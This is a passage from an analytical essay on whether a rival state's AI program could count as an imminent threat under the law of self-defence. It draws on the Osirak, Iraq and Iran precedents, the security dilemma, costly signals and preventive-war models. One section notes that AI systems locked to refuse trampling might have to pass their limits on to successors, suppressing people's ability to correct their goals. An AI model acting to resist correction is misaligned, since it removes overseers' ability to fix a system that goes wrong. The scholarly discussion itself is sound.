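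Other lawyers doubt that the limit would hold. Christine Gray questions whether so wide a reading constrains states in any significant way, and Victor Kattan thinks the Bethlehem Principles let preventive self-defense in "through the back door". James Green worries about how much they leave to subjective judgment. Critics think the reasoning leads to what Marc Weller, referring to the threat from terrorist groups, called "permanent imminence". If a group is always willing to attack and may do so at any time, a government could claim a right of self-defense against it for years. Erakat reports that under President Obama a drone strike might take place up to two years after officials had judged its target an imminent threat.

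O'Meara answers that governments are still restrained when an attack is further off, because they have to prove more. It is harder to show that a later attack is probable, and there is more time for the attacker to reconsider or for peaceful measures to succeed. This is a fair point about honest governments with good evidence, but it depends on someone being able to check the evidence, and Erakat argues that outsiders cannot do so when the case rests on secret intelligence. Two cases that O'Meara discusses support her argument. After a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in 2015, the prime minister spoke of clear evidence that Khan was directing attacks on Britain, but the government did not produce it. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump said that Soleimani had been targeting four American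 embassies, but Trump's defense secretary said he had seen no evidence of that.

Terrorist groups' intentions are seldom in doubt, and O'Meara accepts that a state needs less evidence against a group that has attacked it before. With hidden weapons programs, governments have had to argue about both capability and intention.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq had designed the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel, which faced "nuclear obliteration". Israel said it had to strike before the reactor went "hot" because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over the surrounding population.

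Israel was making a last-window argument, in which the window would close when the reactor started. Its evidence of capability was the reactor, which was in plain view but also had peaceful uses, and it inferred intention mostly from Iraq's long hostility. Israel did not identify a planned nuclear attack, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon.

The argument failed. Every state that spoke in the Security Council's debates denounced the strike. The Council unanimously called it a clear violation of the UN Charter in Resolution 487, and the General Assembly condemned it as aggression. According to Lubell, the Israeli representative cited the British jurist Humphrey Waldock in support of acting early, and the Iraqi representative replied that the quotation left out Waldock's reference to the attack being imminent.

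Governments condemned Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor for different reasons, so the precedent is less clear than the vote suggests. Many rejected preventive self-defense altogether, and some objected that Iraq had not attacked anyone. Britain saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Others defended the right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The United States based its view solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, which leaves open how it would have judged a strike after diplomacy had been exhausted. Green argues that Israel did consider the threat imminent, because it believed it would never have another chance to destroy the reactor. O'Meara thinks the strike does not satisfy even the broad contextual reading of imminence, since the reactor was unfinished and Israel could have gone to the Security Council.

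### The 2002 strategy and the Iraq war

In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the Bush administration proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat to the "capabilities and objectives" of terrorists and of hostile governments that might use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

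Senaratne and Mahingoda, in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, describe the March 2003 invasion of Iraq as "imminence inflation", in which officials presented a speculative danger as an imminent one. The Bush administration claimed that Iraq had an active nuclear program and stocks of chemical and biological weapons, including 30,000 liters of anthrax. It inferred hostile intent from Saddam Hussein's record and alleged links to al-Qaeda. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against waiting for proof that might come as a "mushroom cloud".

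After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no such stocks. The estimates of Iraq's capability were therefore badly wrong, even though capability is supposed to be easier to observe than intention and inspectors had been in the country only weeks earlier. The group did conclude that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart weapons programs once sanctions ended. A government could have been partly right about his long-term wishes, then, even though there was no armed attack to forestall.

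Senaratne and Mahingoda treat the Iraq war as a claim of preemptive self-defense, which describes the public argument better than the formal one. The United States and Britain told the Security Council mainly that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire, so earlier Council resolutions still authorized force. Britain's attorney general later told Parliament that international law does not permit preemptive strikes against threats more remote than an imminent attack. The invasion is therefore weak evidence that states accepted the 2002 doctrine, though it clearly shows how intelligence can fail when officials apply such a doctrine. By 2016, American government statements on self-defense again referred to imminent attacks, which O'Meara reads as an implicit retreat from the doctrine.

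### Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, military sites and nuclear scientists in an operation it named Rising Lion. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said when he announced the operation that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The United States bombed Iran later that month.

Israel had more evidence of both capability and hostility than it had in 1981. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, well above what ordinary power reactors use and a short technical step from weapons grade. Its leaders had spent decades calling for Israel's disappearance, they supported armed groups that fought Israel, and in April and October 2024 Iran had fired missiles directly at Israel.

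The evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb was much weaker. The US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program suspended in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, had found no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, cites both assessments in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. To call a nuclear attack imminent, Israel had to predict that Iran would decide to build a weapon, succeed, and then decide to use it against a country widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

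Senaratne and Mahingoda see the attack as the culmination of a move toward preventive force, in which a state treats unverified threats as sufficient grounds for acting alone. They also object to what they call proxy attribution, which treats attacks by armed groups as attacks by the state that supports them.

One possible defense of Israel avoids the imminence question. Two days after the attack, the Israeli lawyers Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany published an analysis of whether this was a new war or a new stage in an ongoing one. If Israel and Iran were already at war, Israel might not have to show that another attack was imminent before each operation. The American legal adviser had similarly claimed in 2016 that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence each time as long as hostilities continue. Henderson suspects that this reasoning confuses the law on starting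 a war with the law on conducting it.

Lawyers disagree about how long after an attack a state may still act in self-defense. Tom Ruys, a Belgian scholar, would count preventing further attacks in a series as part of the response to earlier ones, but only with compelling evidence that more are coming. O'Meara thinks that once an attack is over and has left no occupation behind, force can be necessary only if another attack is imminent. Iran's last direct attack on Israel had come about eight months before June 2025. On O'Meara's reasoning, Israel still had to identify the next one, and a nuclear weapon that Iran might build later would not qualify. Israel had a better argument based on the missiles Iran already had, but that argument would support strikes on launchers more readily than the killing of nuclear scientists.

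### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of nuclear talks in Geneva and agreed to continue. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit military targets across the country. A strike on a girls' primary school in Minab reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. Netanyahu said the aim was to remove an "existential threat", and President Trump openly sought a change of government.

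Khachatryan regards the campaign as plainly illegal because the Security Council had not authorized it, Iran was not attacking either country when it began, and any earlier Iranian attacks had long since ended. He adds that launching it during negotiations breached the UN Charter's duty of good faith, and that the law forbids overthrowing a government by force whatever threat it poses. He is a critic writing for a policy organization, and he gives little space to the American and Israeli legal case. His evidence about Iran's intentions also fits the first attack better than the second, because the American testimony he relies on came before the June 2025 strikes and was almost a year old by February 2026.

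Suzanne Raine points out in *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* (Engelsberg Ideas) that a successful attack on an enemy's capability makes it harder to argue that the remaining threat is imminent. It also makes it harder for the attacker to see how much capability is left, so the case for a second strike rests on poorer information than the case for the first. Raine does not think hostility between two states can by itself make a threat permanently imminent. If it could, each state could cite the other's hostility to justify striking first. But she concedes that a state limited to acting against threats it can prove imminent would have to watch a danger build until it crossed some threshold.

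Oakley's test, which replaces imminence with necessity, would be easier for the United States and Israel to satisfy on timing. They would still have had to show that alternatives to force had failed or were impracticable, and the agreement to keep talking counts against that. A defender might reply that Iran was using the talks to buy time, but this is another claim about intention and would need evidence from inside the Iranian government.

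Governments reacted quite differently than they had in 1981. France, Germany and Britain called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them as action to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan fears that such responses lend legitimacy to attacks on any state that a powerful neighbor believes might one day develop a threatening capability. A government worried about a rival's AI could use such a rule to justify an attack, but these reactions do not establish it. As O'Meara cautions, silence is not necessarily acceptance, and states often have reasons to avoid criticizing an ally. The American veto also ruled out a Security Council condemnation like Resolution 487.

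### A rival AI project under each version of the test

None of these tests was written with AI in mind, and the precedents all involve known kinds of weapons, but the tests can still be applied to a hypothetical case. A rival state's leading AI company is nine months from finishing a system that experts believe could find and exploit weaknesses in almost any computer network. The company says it will sell the system to businesses. The rival government has made no threats, and nobody outside it knows how it will use the system.

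The only date available is when the AI system will be finished, and that does not show that an attack is close in time. The 2004 panel thought that acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons is not an imminent attack. If that is right, finishing a general-purpose AI system is not one either.

The frightened government has a better argument that this is its last chance to act. Once the company has finished training the system, it can copy the files to other sites within hours, and the rival might use the system to strengthen its own defenses. Bombing the data center in month eight could therefore achieve what bombing it in month ten could not. But later chances might remain, because the company would still need large numbers of specialized chips to run the system at scale, housed in buildings that another state could find and attack. Engineers would disagree about which of these points matters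 more, whereas in 1981 everyone understood what loading fuel into a reactor would change.

Even a proven deadline would not meet Huntsman's requirement of an aggressor poised to attack, and the Tallinn Manual's version also assumes that an attack will start. Marko Milanovic, who has written on how the United States and its allies interpret imminence, describes the attacker as committed to an aggressive course that it will not abandon unless somebody intervenes. The rival in this example is committed to building a system, so the frightened government could call an attack imminent only by treating the system's completion as the harm, as Israel did with the reactor.

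In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration was willing to act without knowing the time and place of an attack, but its standard still referred to an adversary's objectives as well as its capabilities. In Iraq, it used Saddam Hussein's record as evidence of his objectives. That approach would not establish the objectives of a rival government that lacked a comparable record or had several plausible aims.

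**The contextual factors.** Bethlehem's list gives the frightened government the most to work with.

| Factor | What the government could probably show | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | The system will be ready in about nine months and could help with serious cyberattacks | A planned attack, and so a date for one |
| Probability of an attack | Rivalry between the two states and some record of past conduct | Knowledge of what the rival's leaders intend |
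| Pattern of armed activity | Earlier cyber operations by the rival, if it can trace them | A link between those operations and the AI project |
| Likely scale and harm | Expert estimates that hostile use could be catastrophic | A particular attack to which the estimates apply |
| Later chances to act with less harm | Signs that the company is spreading the project over more sites | Proof that later action, or action without force, would fail |

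Without knowing anyone's intention, the government could make a serious case that the harm would be large and that it would have no later chance to act. But the probability and nature of the threat depend almost entirely on intention, because the same system could be a product for the company to sell or a weapon for the army to use against a power grid.

The pattern factor could change the result for some pairs of states. The International Court of Justice appears to accept in principle that several small uses of force can together amount to an armed attack. If a rival had repeatedly damaged a country's hospitals or power stations by cyberattack, and the same military unit was about to receive the new system, the country could argue that it faced the next attack in a series. But most of what rival states are known to do to each other's networks is ordinary spying, which would not count because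 it is not normally a use of force.

Whether the government has satisfied the list therefore depends on whether a strong factor can compensate for a weak one, which the list's supporters left open. If it can, an official could argue that a catastrophic scale and a shrinking opportunity to act outweigh a low or unknown probability. That argument is close to the expected-harm rule and has the same problem of who chooses the numbers. If the government must first identify an attack, as O'Meara believes, it fails regardless of the other factors. His reading fits the three governments' statements better, because they all refer to an imminent attack and Britain and Australia have ruled out force against more remote threats. A government under pressure might still prefer the reading that lets strong factors compensate for weak ones.

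Two of the factors also conflict, because a government that waits for better evidence of a rival's purpose will usually have to accept more danger to bystanders if it strikes. An early strike on a half-built data center with few people inside would do less harm, but the evidence of what the system is for would be weakest at that stage. Israel faced the same trade-off at Osirak and chose to strike earlier.

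The answer could change if, for example, intelligence officers obtained an order for the rival's military to use the system against another country's missile warning network on the day the system became available. The government would then have an identified attack, a high probability and a date, which would make the case much like the submarine's. Under the last-window reading, it could consider acting before the system was finished, but it would still have to show that exposing the plan or disconnecting the network would not be enough.

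### How an AI project differs from a nuclear program

Private companies own most of the leading AI projects. If the feared attacker is the company itself, the case for a strike falls under the unsettled law on armed attacks by non-state groups. Lubell notes that necessity may then require the government considering the strike to let the country where the group is based deal with the threat first. The United States has claimed a right to act when that country is "unwilling or unable" to do so, but other states have contested the doctrine, and it developed in response to groups that were openly at war. A government that declines to shut down a legal business has not obviously failed in any duty. If the feared attacker is the rival state, the government considering the strike must show that the state controls the project or will take it over, and ownership alone will not prove that.

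Ownership also affects who an attack would harm besides the staff. Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, a commercial data center may run hospital records and payment systems alongside the project, some of them for customers in the attacking country.

Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, as Iraq's defenders said in 1981, but physical measurements of uranium can give evidence of its purpose. Power reactors generally run on uranium enriched to around 5 percent, while bombs normally use about 90 percent, so finding material at 60 percent narrows the range of plausible explanations. Most states have also accepted a legal duty to admit IAEA inspectors. For AI, the size of a data center or the amount of computing a company uses in training gives a rough idea of how capable a system may be, but very little indication of its use.

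States have also not agreed on when an AI system becomes a weapon. To make a plutonium bomb, a state has to run a reactor, reprocess the spent fuel and assemble a device, and spies or inspectors may detect each step. But a company's customer service system and a military hacking system could run on the same trained model with different instructions and tools. An operator might switch from one to the other in an afternoon, without moving material or building anything new. A government that had decided to wait until its last chance to act would then need to know about a decision that left no trace outside the operator's own computers.

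## Whether a rival's intentions can be read from its AI program

A government usually has to judge from outside what a rival intends to do with AI. Scholars of international relations have long studied the same problem with armies and missiles, where a fearful state and an aggressive one often buy the same weapons.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and look hostile to them. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of when the dilemma is severe. One of its examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum treated a British railway to the region as a defensive gain and a Russian railway to the same place as an offensive one, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

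In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because even a state that only wants to be safe may do best by striking first. It is also worse when offensive and defensive preparations look the same, because a peaceful state then cannot show that it is peaceful. Combining these two variables gives four situations.

| | Offensive and defensive preparations look alike | Offensive and defensive preparations look different |
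|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easier | The most dangerous case: peaceful states have reason to strike first, and nobody can identify them | Aggressors give themselves away, but their neighbors may have little time to respond |
| Defending is easier | States misread each other, but each can protect itself without threatening the others much | The safest case: states can buy defenses that alarm nobody |

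Trager (2024) disputes part of this picture in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, using a formal model of two states to argue that a greater advantage for the attacker can sometimes lead to better outcomes. The security dilemma also explains only conflicts between states that mainly want security. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being surprised that Jervis did not think the dilemma had caused the Cold War. Whether it explains the rivalry between the United States and China over AI depends on what the two governments want, which each finds hard to observe in the other.

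Writers disagree about whether AI favors the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would make a disarming first strike reliable. He argues that an attacker could not rehearse such a complex operation under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and keep its systems off outside networks.

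AI programs are also targets. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. If a state can wreck a rival's program more easily than it can protect its own, both sides have a reason to act early. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

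### Telling military AI from civilian AI

AI looks worse than most technologies on Jervis's other variable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and both are spread so widely through the economy and the armed forces that inspectors could not separate them without seeing secrets that states refuse to share. Nuclear technology, by contrast, occupies a small number of dedicated facilities, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To establish what an AI model is for, an inspector might need its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

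Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to speed up the conversion of civilian technology to military use. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. With AI, such conversions might take hours instead of months. Physical clues would disappear too. A self-steering cargo ship could carry missile launchers and still look like any other.

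Policy could restore some of the differences between military and civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set comparable standards, such as separate hardware and networks for military AI, or markings that others can verify.

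Such standards would be of limited help to a worried government. They would show that a system was military, but Jervis's variable is whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. A military system that finds flaws in software could help its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's. A state planning a surprise attack would also have strong reason to leave its system unmarked.

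### Reading words and records

When the technology reveals little, governments turn to what a rival says and how it has behaved. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions. When a state's words and actions conflict, he expects others to believe the actions.

American AI policy shows how widely readings can differ. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for removing barriers to innovation, was titled "Winning the Race". An official in Beijing could take that title as evidence of a bid for dominance. NIPP (2026), an American research institute, instead complains that the plan mentions China only twice and shows no concern about China's political goals. NIPP itself attributes "revisionist intentions" to China, meaning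 that China wants to overturn the international order. It dismisses as baseless the claim in the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy that "a decent peace" with China is possible. These two American assessments of China point to very different policies.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government can give them as readily as a peaceful one. A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because an actor with other intentions would be unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which Patell and Guest published in February 2026, examines whether the United States could use such signals to reassure its rivals. They consider the fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to end a rival's existence as an independent state, which they call trampling.

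Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, according to when the government incurs the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose dominating the rival is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If the rival starts a preventive war to stop the American program, either type of American government loses 10.

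A government ties its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. For example, the president could promise publicly that the United States will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. In the model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling, which is set at 100. The damage to reputation would probably be smaller than that. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

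Even a penalty big enough to make a government keep its promise would not normally reveal what the government wants. Aggressive and restrained leaders would both make and keep the promise, so the rival would be safe without learning which kind it faced. Patell and Guest find an exception when aggressive leaders are so afraid of losing their lead that they would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused. Those leaders might refuse to make the promise, revealing that they are aggressive.

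A government pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterward. For example, it could spend heavily on research into making AI systems obey a rule against violating other countries' sovereignty. With the numbers above, a restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 110, because the signal would spare it the war and also preserve its chance to trample the rival. Any price too high for the aggressive government would therefore also be too high for the restrained one. Research spending is also a weak signal because developers already want AI systems that follow rules and would pay for some of the research anyway.

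**Installment costs** fall due later, and again the government owes them whatever it does. The political scientist Kai Quek gives the example of maintaining a military base in a country one has promised to defend. An AI equivalent would be a commitment to pay outside auditors every year to examine military AI systems. The audits might turn up useful information, but the spending alone would be little evidence of peaceful intentions, since an aggressive government would keep paying until it was ready to strike.

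With **reducible costs**, the government pays in advance and can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does. Quek's example is building bomb shelters. Shelters are worth their cost only if war comes, so building them signals a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea to signal restraint. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked a rival. The penalty would not depend on voters or foreign opinion. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gain from trampling, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back. The host could reduce that risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack.

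### Power shift and type shift

A signal sent today has to remain convincing after the sender has become far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Good behavior by a country that others can still punish is poor evidence of how it will behave once they can't. Financial penalties may also become less of a deterrent, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

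The type shift problem is that the aims of the state sending a signal may change. Standard signaling models assign each state a fixed "type", here restrained or aggressive. But governments replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds. A rival may also suspect that the prospect of dominance will make moderate people more ambitious.

An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* works out how much change a rival can tolerate. Let p be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it gains the advantage, c the cost to the rival of fighting a preventive war now, and V the rival's loss if the other side tramples it. Waiting then carries an expected loss of p × V, and fighting costs c. The rival holds back only if

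p ≤ c / V

If being trampled is 20 times as bad as the war, the rival will fight once it thinks the chance that the government's leaders will turn aggressive exceeds 5 percent, even if it fully believes they are restrained today. This calculation resembles the expected-harm rule, but it predicts what the rival would do, not whether the rival would be justified. It also assumes that leaders who turned aggressive would break their commitment. If even aggressive leaders would lose more than they gained by breaking it, their change of heart would not matter.

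### What the United States could do

For the near future, Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures, none of which they think would be enough alone. Continued diplomacy would help with type shift, because each new assurance gives some information about the current leaders. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.

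Congress could also take more control over a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill applied to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled attack that ended within a day or used no soldiers. Patell and Guest would also narrow the exceptions that let a president keep covert action secret from most of Congress, and end the special secrecy that can limit knowledge of a weapons program to a few legislators and staff. They admit that these steps could backfire, since a new rule on AI weapons might convince a rival that the weapons are close.

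They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or nearly so. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even when an operator asked. Such a guarantee would remove the need to know anyone's intentions. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to believe both that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even an AI system that designed no weapons could make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

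To prevent that, each system would have to pass its limits on to the next. Patell and Guest note that this would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI system's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. To reassure its rival about an attack, the United States would be making it harder to correct a system that went wrong, and the rival has reason to fear such a system too.

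Patell and Guest's most speculative proposals are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and switches that cut power to military data centers if the United States strikes first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

### Whether uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it to crush rivals. But they expect real rivals to be less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that American leaders would use it to destroy other countries. It may also expect to catch up, in which case the commitment only has to last until then.

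Extending the formula shows why these doubts matter. In the earlier example, the rival would tolerate a 5 percent chance that American leaders turned aggressive. If it thinks the United States has only a 25 percent chance of gaining the advantage, it can tolerate a 20 percent chance that they turn aggressive, because 0.25 × 0.2 is also 5 percent. If it puts the chance of the advantage at 5 percent or less, it has no reason to fight even if it is sure the United States is hostile.

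Other kinds of uncertainty are less helpful. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, sees the main danger in a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable, but Miles Brundage argues in his own chapter that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security. A rival can wait if it doubts that decisive superiority is possible, but it may feel unable to wait if it believes such superiority is possible and cannot tell how close the other side is to achieving it.

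Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a rival could be reassured. They write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" and that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They therefore expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of ASI as an imminent threat to their existence. Their essay defends MAIM, a proposed regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust.

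Both arguments are theoretical, and they partly concern different situations. Hendrycks and Khoja are most persuasive about a state that already has superintelligence and that nobody can punish, where the power shift problem is worst. Patell and Guest are more persuasive about the years before that, when a rival is still unsure what the technology can do. But even if no state could ever trust the owner of a superintelligence, that would not show that the owner planned an attack.

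Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state kept strengthening its AI project against sabotage while rejecting transparency and negotiation, despite escalating pressure, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. But a peaceful state would also want to protect a project that others had been sabotaging, and might refuse to open it to them. Mueller recommends that states reduce the vulnerabilities that might invite an attack, and notes that most protective measures add little offensive power. Jervis describes a similar dispute from 1932, when Germany claimed that France's border forts were offensive.

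### When the developer is a company

Most of the evidence about American AI comes from companies, whose aims may differ from the government's. Hoover Institution (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. A foreign government can easily confuse them. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that surpassed the best human players of Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

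A rival has some reason to treat private AI development as part of a government's program. A government can buy what companies develop, and in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies also take part in debates about strategy. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to analyze how AI affects deterrence and the projection of force. Someone already suspicious of OpenAI could cite the paper as proof that the company works closely with the state, although interviewing officials does not show that it takes orders from them.

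Confusing a company's intentions with its government's can distort a judgment of imminence. A company's promise of peaceful use does not bind its government, which might later take over the system, and a company's boast may be no evidence of what the government intends. Mueller observes that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, and that the American government has a relatively small voice beside theirs. A foreign intelligence service could therefore mistake a sales pitch for a national plan. It could also mistake a military program for a commercial one, since visible commercial work can provide cover for military work, as Vaynman and Volpe point out.

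### Hidden, unformed and changeable intentions

Someone who calls a rival's intentions unknowable may mean that its leaders are hiding them, have not formed them yet, or might change them after gaining power. Each claim has different consequences for whether an attack is imminent.

If leaders have decided to attack and are concealing it, other states might discover the decision. A leaked order to attack, as in the missile-warning example, could meet even the older reading of imminence if the means were ready and the date was near. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a planned attack, because companies hide ordinary work from competitors and governments hide defensive work from everyone. A state facing this problem has a reason to put more effort into intelligence, but it can't treat a lack of evidence as proof that an attack is or isn't planned.

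If the leaders have not decided what the system is for, there is no plan for a spy to discover, and even McMahan's imaginary detector of intentions would find no intention to attack. The claim that an attack is imminent is then false, and better intelligence would only confirm this. The claim is also false on the last-window reading, which presupposes an attack too. A general-purpose AI project may well remain at this stage for years, because its backers do not yet know what the finished system will be able to do.

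Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present intentions would not show whether they will change. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the 'Security Dilemma'* (2024) reports the political scientist Stephen Walt's argument that even if NATO has no aggressive designs on Russia, Russia might still have valid reasons to see NATO's eastward expansion as threatening, because benign intentions do not always last. A rising AI power faces the same suspicion and may be unable to commit itself to future restraint, which scholars call a commitment problem.

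A rival's intentions could worsen, which can make fear reasonable, but this is true of every powerful state and does not identify an attack, a target or a date. Intentions can also improve. Mueller expects both the United States and China to change leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI arrives, so predicting that either country will misuse AGI partly means predicting what leaders who have not yet taken office will do.

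## Whether a rival's coming AI dominance is itself an imminent threat

A government that cannot find out what its rival intends to do with powerful AI may decide that intentions no longer matter. A rival that will soon be strong enough to dictate terms to everyone else may seem dangerous whoever its leaders are by then. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states in this position start wars. It explains why a government might be tempted to strike a rival's AI program, but it offers much less justification for doing so.

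### Preventive war as a commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extends the theory. Because war is destructive, two states should normally be able to divide what they are quarrelling over in a way that both prefer to fighting. A state that is growing stronger can offer its neighbor generous terms today, but it can't guarantee the same terms later, since no court could make it keep the promise. The neighbor may then attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both governments would have preferred a lasting agreement.

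A two-period example shows how large the change in power has to be. Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing something worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. If they fight today, the rising state wins a share p1 and keeps it in both periods. If they fight tomorrow, it wins a larger share, p2. War costs the declining state c. By fighting today, the declining state gets

2(1 − p1) − c

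If it waits, the most the rising state can offer it today is everything, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will insist on the share it could win by force, leaving 1 − p2. (This ignores the rising state's own war costs, which would make it slightly more generous.) Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − p2), and the declining state fights if

p2 > 2p1 + c

Suppose p1 is 0.4 and c is 0.1. Fighting today is worth 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks only if the rising state's share tomorrow would exceed 0.9.

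To apply this to AI, let q be the probability that the rising state's AI program gives it total dominance, which makes p2 equal to 1. If the program fails, p2 remains 0.4. The expected value of p2 is then 0.4 + 0.6q. This exceeds 0.9 only when q is above about 0.83, so the declining state would have to be quite confident that dominance was coming.

That threshold assumes that the rising state gives up everything today to avoid a war. If it concedes nothing, the declining state keeps its current 0.6 and fights once q exceeds about 0.17. Between 0.17 and that threshold, a deal can prevent the war. If q is 0.5, the rising state would have to let the declining state have 0.8 today. The cost of war matters just as much.

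| Cost of war to the declining state (c) | What the rising state concedes today | The declining state fights if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everything | about 83% |
| 0.1 | Nothing | about 17% |
| 0.3 | Everything | no possible value |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 50% |
| 0.7 | Nothing | no possible value |

The losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed the value of everything the two states were dividing. The declining state would then never choose to fight, unless it expected its rival's dominance to lead to its own destruction, in which case it would lose far more by waiting than the example allows. The example also assumes that a war settles the division for good, but bombing a data center might only delay the rival's program by a year or two, after which the declining state would face the same choice again.

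### An incentive is not a justification

The formula does not include hostile intention, so it applies even if the rising state's leaders plan no attack and sincerely want peace. The example assumes only that they, or their successors, will bargain with whatever strength they have. A government can use costly signals to show that it would hold back, but the formula treats all rising states alike.

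This makes the theory useful for predicting wars but a poor guide to whether they are justified. A company that is losing its market has an incentive to burn down a competitor's new factory, but that doesn't give it the right to do so. Walzer's test required a manifest intent to injure, and Huntsman's required an aggressor poised to attack. A state can satisfy the formula without meeting either requirement. Becoming stronger is also not generally unlawful. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted a limit.

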